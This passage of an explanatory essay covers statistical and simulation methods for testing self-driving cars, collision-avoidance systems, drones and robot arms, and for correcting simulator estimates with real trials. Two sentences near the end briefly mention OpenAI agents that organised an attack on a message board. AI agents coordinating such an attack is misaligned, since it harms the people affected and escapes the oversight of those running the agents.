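In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the search and plain random sampling equal computing time. The search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none. But the random runs used only 100 starting positions, many of which may have been fairly safe. Random sampling can find near collisions when it runs on a larger scale and the starting positions also vary. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory studies, one set of more than 75 million simulated encounters gave a near-collision probability of 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS.

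Those studies measure how often the system fails, which the search can't do. The 18 near collisions in 100 searches aren't an 18% failure rate, because the algorithm was designed to cause them.

The search can also show where a safer system is worse than the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, and rewarded the search for finding paths on which only one system failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found near collisions that happened only with ACAS X from 10 of them, and only with TCAS from 22. In some of the ACAS X cases, an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS does. This avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to stop a fast climb. Designers could make it warn earlier, but pilots would then get more alerts on ordinary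 flights.

### From one failure to a failure rate

Engineers can estimate a failure rate by combining a search with importance sampling, which samples dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in normal use and then corrects for the oversampling. Each run's weight is the probability of its scenario in normal use divided by its probability under the new sampling. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

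If engineers estimate a small failure rate F from n ordinary runs, the relative error is about 1/√(nF). For a 10% error, nF must be 100, so they need to see about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs.

Suppose a new scheme makes the failure occur in 10% of runs, and every failed run has the same weight. That weight must be one in 100,000, because 10% of it must equal the failure's true probability of one in a million. Only the share of runs that fail is still uncertain, so the relative error after n runs is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or √(9/n). It falls to 10% after 900 runs, about 90 of which fail.

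In practice the weights are rarely equal, and a bad scheme can be worse than none. Suppose the same system can fail in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of one in two million. The scheme makes A happen in 10% of runs but B in only one run in 10 million. After 900 runs, the engineers will almost certainly have seen about 90 cases of A and none of B, so they will report half the true failure rate with an apparent error of about 10%.

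The method is still correct on average, but that doesn't help them. B will turn up in about one of every 11,000 such experiments. Its weight is 5, compared with 0.000005 for each case of A, so that experiment's estimate will be more than 5,000 failures per million runs. If the scheme could never sample B, the average would be wrong too.

To design a good scheme, the engineers therefore need to know about the other paths that contribute much to the failure rate, as well as the most likely one, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

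### Thousands of times faster on the test track

Self-driving cars are an obvious use for importance sampling, because Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing that they are safe would take a very large number of miles. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) let the surrounding cars behave normally most of the time and occasionally made one do something dangerous. They found that these occasional dangerous moves could greatly reduce the miles needed without biasing the result.

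It is hard to teach the surrounding cars when to be dangerous, because they learn by reinforcement learning and most moments on the road contain almost no information about crashes. In 2023, Feng and several of the same researchers described a remedy called dense reinforcement learning in *Nature*. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for self-driving cars, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a dangerous moment.

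They then put a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks and added simulated traffic around it. Their trained traffic made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the results would apply only to the kind of traffic in the simulation.

Researchers have therefore since tried to make simulated traffic more realistic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulated urban environment that reproduces the frequency, types and severity of real crashes. The same paper notes that people may drive differently around a self-driving car, which records of ordinary traffic can't show. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, the data for Mcity's simulations come from sensors at junctions in Ann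 Arbor and Detroit. Drivers elsewhere may have different habits.

Researchers can also choose tests from recorded drives. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the set is representative and includes high-risk situations. This keeps the tests close to real events, but they can't include an event that nobody recorded.

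### Fuzzing a search-and-rescue drone

Fuzzing means giving a system many varied inputs, including strange or badly timed ones, and watching what breaks. Programmers have long used it to find security holes. It doesn't need a model of how likely each input is, so it is easier to set up than adaptive stress testing, but it doesn't show which failures are most likely.

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) built a drone fuzzer called SaFUZZ and tried it on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group had been developing for eight years. Drones in such a system run several layers of software, each with its own modes, and a person on the ground can also take over. SaFUZZ sends a command at a chosen point in a simulated mission and varies both the command's delay and conditions such as wind and satellite navigation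 errors.

In 248 hours, the fuzzer ran 11,160 simulated tests, of which 77 failed. The researchers grouped these failures into 11 distinct cases. Three were mistakes in the rules SaFUZZ used to decide whether a test had failed, and the other eight were real faults in the simulated software.

In one of the eight, the drone did not respond to a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. The command failed in all 20 runs when it came within a second, in 65% of runs when it came after one to five seconds, and never when it came later. The team traced the fault to a mode that the drone leaves partway through take-off. A test that always sent the command at the same moment could easily have missed it.

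The researchers ran SaFUZZ on a copy of the software from January 2024 and compared the results with what the developers had found on their own over the next 18 months. Despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers had found only one of the eight.

Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the faults on a real drone. They left out one because they couldn't control the satellite signals outdoors, and another because it might have caused a crash. Four of the six happened again. In one of these, the drone kept switching between landing and flying its mission, and nearly crashed before the safety pilot took over.

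Four of the six faults recurred on the real drone, which is close to the 62.5% in Fremont and colleagues' track tests, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 96%. Both faults that didn't recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone shouldn't cross. The simulator had raised false alarms there, but the real drone's geofence also behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected.

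The field trial repeated only simulated failures on the real drone. The other 11,083 simulated runs were mostly passes, along with some in which the planned conditions never arose. The trial therefore doesn't show how often the simulator gives false confidence by passing a run that would fail in reality.

### Mixing cheap and detailed simulators

A search needs many runs, and a detailed driving simulator may take minutes for each. Simpler simulators are faster because they give the car the exact position of every object and use cruder physics, but they get more outcomes wrong.

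*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses both a simple simulator that takes little compute and a detailed one. It first runs a few hundred scenarios in both and trains a small model to predict when the two will agree on whether the car passes, which is easier than predicting whether the car will crash. During the search, it runs a scenario in the simple simulator if the model predicts agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise.

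The method was tested on two driving systems and three tasks. The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those that occurred in the detailed simulator.

| Task | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

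Across the three tasks, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, and it ran the detailed simulator 31% less often.

Sorokin and colleagues' figures suggest that the learned choice of simulator, which they credit for this improvement, was only part of the reason. In the lane-changing task, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that sent scenarios to one simulator or the other at random. The random version must therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice the 16 found with the detailed simulator alone.

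The less detailed simulator was a poor predictor of danger. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for the first driving system and 62.3% for the second, but almost all of the matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. The researchers also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator during the search and reran them in the detailed one. 20% of these passes became failures in the pedestrian task, and 16% did in the lane-changing task.

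The detailed simulator's results were the standard for correctness throughout, so none of these numbers measures how often either simulator matches what would happen on a real road. If a system would fail there in a way that neither simulator can reproduce, both record a success.

### Edge cases written by language models

The methods so far vary things that an engineer has already listed, such as a pedestrian's speed or a pilot's turn. The text used to train a language model describes far more kinds of trouble than anyone could list.

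*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a method that uses two language models running on a laptop. The first reads the safety requirements and a description of the system and its surroundings, then writes a scenario in a structured format. The second criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the revised scenario and returns scores, which determine whether the first model should write a similar scenario or try something new. Hodge and colleagues report that this method uncovered hazards at a higher rate than the methods they compared it with.

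The second model is partly meant to reject unrealistic scenarios, but it could also reject some of the most valuable ones. A strict model might have rejected the Cruise collision as too unlikely, for example. Developers could keep the rejected scenarios and have a person read a sample of them.

A language model can also generate scenarios that the simulator can't represent. If it generates one in which a mattress falls from a lorry, and the simulator has no falling objects, the test can't run. The scenario is still useful if an engineer sees it and adds falling objects to the simulator, but the search can't test it until then. The fact that a language model generated a scenario also doesn't show how often it happens.

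### What a search leaves out

An ordinary simulated test gives each scenario s a share q(s) of the runs. A search changes these shares, and can raise the share of a dangerous scenario from one in a billion to one in ten. But it can do this only within the simulator's support, the set of scenarios that the simulator can produce. Outside the support, q(s) stays zero, so a search doesn't reduce the error from failures in missing scenarios, which is the first row of the error table near the start.

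In the invented example there, the simulator lacked the novel scenarios, so its estimate settled at 2 failures per million cases instead of the true 12. Random sampling would take about 50 million runs to get within 10% of that wrong estimate, while a good importance-sampling scheme might take 900.

The tests of ACAS X provide a real example. When Lee and colleagues added a third aircraft, they found encounters in which the systems on all three sent one another conflicting messages and told every pilot to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft closed in without gaining any vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and this problem needs at least three aircraft, so no search of two-aircraft encounters could have found it. The developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause the problem.

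The simulator also left out sensor noise, and its pilots always obeyed ACAS X perfectly after a fixed delay. It included no pilots who took ten seconds to react or never reacted, although failures would have been much easier to find with such pilots.

The probabilities also come from historical data, which creates a separate problem. In adaptive stress testing, p(x | s) determines which failures count as likely, and importance sampling uses the same kind of probability to calculate its weights. If the traffic model makes some manoeuvre ten times too rare, the estimated rate of failures that depend on it will be ten times too low, and extra runs won't correct it. The model can also make events too common. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft, and judged them "even more rare than our model predicts". The simulator left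 out the early warning of nearby traffic that makes real pilots less likely to blunder this way.

### Whether simple changes are enough

Engineers who rely on simulators can reasonably reply that they don't need to simulate the exact event that will cause an accident, because strange events often expose the same weakness as simple ones. For instance, the fever test suggested for the sepsis alarm didn't require anyone to imagine COVID-19. The drone that ignored its pilot during take-off would have done so in any emergency, whether a child had run underneath it or a helicopter had appeared.

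Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, tested ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. Their search program started with simple layouts, such as a narrow corridor, and repeatedly moved, resized and turned the obstacles to make the robot's task harder. One experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of the resulting missions. A second completed 71.2%, although part of that gap may be because the tests were built around the first program's weaknesses. The manufacturer then used the method for six months on five of its own navigation programs, and its engineers reported that it found faults that manual testing had missed.

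In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Naziri, Stocco and two co-authors started from simulated drives that had ended safely. They made small changes at the moments when the car had come closest to failing, such as replacing a slow vehicle with a faster one. This exposed more than twice as many failures as making changes at random moments. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which a fairly crude simulator was enough to reveal bugs in a robot's navigation.

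The reply works when the weakness lies in something the simulator already includes. If every simulated floor is solid, rearranging obstacles would not show how ANYmal handles a floor that gives way. Changing the prompts of a single OpenAI agent would not have shown what 1,200 agents do with a message board. In these cases, someone has to add what the simulator lacks before even a simple change can reveal the failure.

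Engineers must also be able to recognise a failure. A simulated collision is obvious, but a wrong forecast may not be. Suppose weather researchers edit old data to make a storm stronger than any on record, and a learned model predicts that it will weaken. They can't tell whether the prediction is wrong unless they know what a real storm of that strength would have done.

So the reply is a strong argument for searching but a weak one for trusting a system that has passed. If a small change to a corridor stops a robot, engineers have found something to fix, however unlikely that corridor is. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, even for scenarios inside the simulator. Lee and colleagues found no near collision from 82 of their 100 starting positions, and they say they can't tell in such cases whether none was possible or the search missed one.

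## Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

However thoroughly engineers search a simulator, the results contain the simulator's errors. Engineers can measure those errors by repeating some of the simulated tests in the real world, as Fremont and colleagues did with a dummy pedestrian. They can then use the measurements to correct the simulator's estimate of the overall failure rate.

Much of the recent work on this concerns robot arms. The program that controls the arm, called a policy, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually try a policy only 20 to 40 times on real hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how researchers test them, calculates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. If two policies get 20 trials each and one scores 18 percentage points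 higher, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that it is the worse policy.

### A simulator that predicts video

In an ordinary robot simulator, engineers build a 3D model of every object and set its weight and friction. A learned world simulator is a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would record after a given movement. It starts from a real photograph of the scene. The policy chooses a movement based on the photograph, the video model generates the next images, and the policy chooses again. Engineers don't have to model the objects, because the video model has learned from many videos how things tend to look and move.

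Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Its researchers further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting simulator predicts four camera views at once. They used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People judged from each eight-second video whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, which also covered the unfamiliar scenes described below.

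The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But the rates it predicted were too low.

The researchers measured agreement between predicted and real success rates in two ways. The first, the Pearson correlation, is 1 when the two sets of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The second, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), is based on pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. For each policy, the researchers took the largest real difference in success rate among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averaged these differences over all policies. An MMRV of 0 means that every pair is in the right order.

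Neither measure penalises a simulator for predicting the wrong success rates, as long as it gets the policies' order and the relative gaps between them right. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in real trials and a simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best policy, but a regulator using it to estimate how often that policy fails would get 60% instead of 20%.

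### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

On average, DeepMind's simulator predicted failures that didn't happen more often than it missed ones that did. Other simulators err in the opposite direction. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared trials of several robot-arm policies in a conventional simulator and in reality. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. In 57 pairs of trials the robot succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot could easily knock it out of place.

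Video models can also show successes that would not happen. When a robot's grip fails, a model trained mostly on successful grasps may still show the object rising with the hand. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that this was most noticeable in existing models when the policy rarely succeeded. The best-fit line through their predictions would give a policy that never succeeds a score of about 9%. A model trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the typical error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so its average error was close to zero. The "real" results came from another simulator, so the errors against an actual robot could be larger.

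The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicted the success rates of six policies with a correlation of 0.983, based on 90 sessions for each policy. However, the researchers gave the model each policy's sequence of actions instead of letting the policy react to the generated images. This is an easier test, because a small error in an early image can't change the policy's later movements. GPT-5 judged whether the robot had succeeded. *RoboWorld* (2026) lets the policy react to each generated image and also uses an AI judge. Automated judging makes large tests cheaper but adds another possible source of error.

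### Unfamiliar objects and scenes

DeepMind's team also tested conditions that the policies had not trained on. They used an image-editing model to add a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up to a photograph of a familiar scene. They ran five of the policies in the edited scenes, then recreated the scenes with real cloths and toys.

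For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up most. The correlation between the predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. If the correlation covers only the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence on its own, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would show one at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The predicted rates were again too low. All five policies did badly with new objects, so the test couldn't show much about whether the simulator ranks policies correctly on new objects.

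The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

The researchers then looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the team recreated the scenes with real props. These discoveries are useful, and nobody had to risk injury to make them, but they don't show how many dangerous behaviours the simulator missed.

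Veo has learned from far more videos than the robot has, so its training data may include brushes like one that is new to the policy. The main attraction of a learned simulator is that it can add scenarios the robot's own data lacks. The risk is that it will show something plausible but wrong. DeepMind's researchers report that their simulator still has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. The researchers also had no results for tasks longer than eight seconds.

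### Waymo's elephant

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model for testing its driverless cars. Waymo says in *The Waymo World Model* (2026) that it is based on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser light) as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant.

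Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the model to help it expand to more places. The company calls the simulations hyper-realistic, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures or comparison with real drives. DeepMind's robot study, by contrast, showed that its simulator's success rates were wrong. Waymo may have done similar tests privately. It has nearly 200 million driverless miles of driving behind it, so it could recreate recorded drives and check whether the simulated car brakes when the real one did.

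That check would be good evidence about ordinary traffic but not about a tornado. Waymo could test some parts of the rare scenes separately, for instance by comparing simulated lidar data for an elephant with lidar data from a real one. It would be much harder to check whether the simulated elephant reacts to the car as a real one would.

### How the correction works

Engineers don't have to make a simulator accurate before they can use its results. They can run a large number of simulated tests, choose some of them at random, repeat those in the real world, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Then

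corrected failure rate = average of all simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots.

As a made-up example, suppose a system fails in 5% of 100,000 simulated runs, and engineers repeat 200 of the 100,000 runs, chosen at random, in the real world.

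| | Failed in reality | Passed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Passed in simulation | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

Eight runs failed only in reality and two failed only in simulation, so the average difference is (8 − 2)/200, or 3 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 5% + 3% = 8%.

The correction makes the estimate more precise, even though the 200 real trials give 8% on their own. The 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points for the real trials alone and about 3.1 for the corrected rate. Engineers would need about 300 real trials to get the same precision without the simulator.

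The improvement comes from knowing how hard the 200 chosen tests were. Suppose they had, by chance, included four more hard tests that failed in both simulation and reality. The real trials alone would then give a failure rate of 10%. The corrected rate would still be 8%, because those four tests add nothing to the difference between simulation and reality.

The simple correction can also make the estimate less precise. If 13 runs had failed only in reality and seven only in simulation, the average difference would still be 3 points, but the margin of error would rise to about 4.4 points, and the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulator. Correction helps only when the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do.

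A related method, control variates, deals with this by giving the simulator less weight when it is a poor guide. It multiplies the simulated results by a number β, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs and k additional simulated runs, the variance (the square of the standard error) becomes

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of the real results,

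where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If k is very large, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81%, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. In the example above, ρ is about 0.61, and the margin of error would fall slightly further, to about 3.0 points.

Engineers have to estimate β and the variance from the pairs, and with few pairs the margin of error can be too small. When Badithela and colleagues tested control variates by treating one simulator as reality, the intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs. Their own method guarantees the stated confidence level for any number of pairs.

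### How many real trials it saves

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulated objects, the correction narrowed the interval around one policy's score by 14%. Without the simulator, they would have needed over 25% more real trials to narrow it that much. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

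For a second policy, the gain depended on one starting position. With objects in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of real trials. When the researchers left out the position where the robot did worst, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator correctly showed that position as harder than the others, but it couldn't predict smaller differences. Running more simulations wouldn't have helped, because the total uncertainty can't fall below the uncertainty in the paired differences.

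Luo and colleagues report a much larger gain for self-driving cars. They estimated how close a car comes, on average, to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulations, their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, which is less surprising given that their simulator reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives and they ran the same driving software in both. Every drive also gave them a distance to measure, but crashes are so rare that 138 pairs would probably contain none.

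The same method barely changed the variance on a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07. Using a small model trained to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed reduced the variance by about 6%.

### Betting on the next trial

It can be hard to pair real trials with matching simulated ones. A real robot doesn't put an object down in exactly the same place twice, and some real situations have no simulated equivalent. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids the need for pairs by using simulators to place imaginary bets on real trials.

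Suppose engineers want to test whether a robot's success rate could be as low as 50%. They start with £1 and bet on success at even odds in each trial. If they stake half their money each time, a success multiplies it by 1.5 and a failure halves it. If the true rate is 50%, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. So if they reach £20, they can reject 50% with 95% confidence. Eight successes in a row would be enough. If a simulator predicts that the robot will almost always succeed, they can stake 95% of their money each time. Five successes in a row would then be enough, because each multiplies their money by 1.95, but a single failure would lose 95% of it.

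Engineers repeat this for every possible success rate, and the rates they can't reject form the interval. They use many simulators at once and give more weight to those that have predicted the real results well so far. A bad simulator leads to losing bets and a wide interval, but it can't make the interval falsely narrow, because only real trials count as evidence. Chen and Weng report that their intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those from other methods, or 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. The approach builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which used bets to produce a single estimate without an interval.

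### What the correction can't cover

All these methods assume that the real trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. A correction from 200 drives in Phoenix applies to driving in Phoenix at that time of year. Engineers who find their tests by searching for failures can't average the results this way unless they correct for how they chose the tests. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often contain too many interesting or dangerous situations.

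Of the four errors described at the start, the paired correction deals with wrong simulated outcomes but can't make up for missing scenarios. In the invented example there, one case in 10,000 was novel, so 200 random pairs would have only about a 2% chance of including one. Even if they did include one, the engineers might discard that drive because the simulator couldn't represent what happened, leaving the drive without a simulated twin. This would remove the kind of case the simulator lacks. It would be better to keep the drive and count the simulated result as a pass, since the correction remains valid even when the simulator is wrong.

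Rare failures are a problem even without novel scenarios. Suppose that a system passes a billion simulated runs, and that 200 real trials all agree with the simulator. By the rule of three, the system might still fail in up to 1.5% of real cases. The billion runs don't lower that bound, because the engineers have checked only 200 of them against real trials.

Pairs of simulated and real trials can also go out of date when the software changes. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that military software now has to change within days or hours. An update can change a system's behaviour in simulation and in reality by different amounts, so engineers would need new pairs before they could rely on the old correction.

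### What the rules require

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which was based on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. That correction was reasonable for small pieces of foam, but nobody had checked it for a large one. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members.

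The standard, first issued in 2008, has engineers rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data, and how well the engineers understand the uncertainty in the results. The top score for validation requires agreement with data from the real system in use. Engineers must also warn decision-makers when they have used a model outside its stated limits. The ratings make it harder to present a result like Crater's without mentioning how far it extrapolates from the tests, but they don't give the probability that the simulation is right.

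The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they can show it is credible. UN guidelines from the same year take a similar approach. Both cover five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it matches real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain. Manufacturers have to compare simulated results with physical tests and state the simulator's known limitations. Neither document sets a single figure for how close the match must be, so the decision depends largely on the assessors' judgement.

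These rules address misuse of a simulator better than they address novel scenarios. A manufacturer can list the limitations it knows about, but not a kind of accident that nobody has thought of. Partly for this reason, the EU and the UN also want physical tests, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use.

### Releasing a system gradually

A developer can limit the harm from unknown failures by starting with a few copies of a system, watching them closely, and adding more only if they do well. Suppose a fault causes an accident once in 100,000 trips, and engineers need three days after the first accident to find the cause and stop the cars. A fleet of 100 cars, each making 20 trips a day, would have its first accident after about 50 days on average, and probably no others before the engineers stopped it. A fleet of 10,000 cars would have about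 two accidents a day, or about six more during those three days.

A small fleet can't reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as the flood of confirmation requests from Waymo's cars or the attack that OpenAI's agents organised on their message board. Each expansion therefore creates new scenarios, and developers should treat it as a new test.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on it in time. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds, but the car was already dragging the woman. For failures that fast, the system itself has to detect the problem and respond safely. It can't rely on its own confidence to do this, because a system can be confidently wrong, as the Air Force's target-recognition program was. A separate check might compare incoming sensor data with the data from testing and flag anything very different. Such a check will miss some new situations and raise false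 alarms about harmless ones. Developers also need to give the system a safe fallback, and stopping isn't always safe, as the drone boats and the dark junctions showed.

Real use also provides new pairs for correcting the simulator. A robotaxi company could recreate a random sample of each week's trips in its simulator and compare the results with what happened on the road. If the differences grew, engineers would know that the old correction no longer held, perhaps because the company had moved into a new city or people had begun to drive differently around its cars. The sample should include uneventful trips as well as accidents, because accidents alone can't show how often the simulator predicts a failure that doesn't happen.
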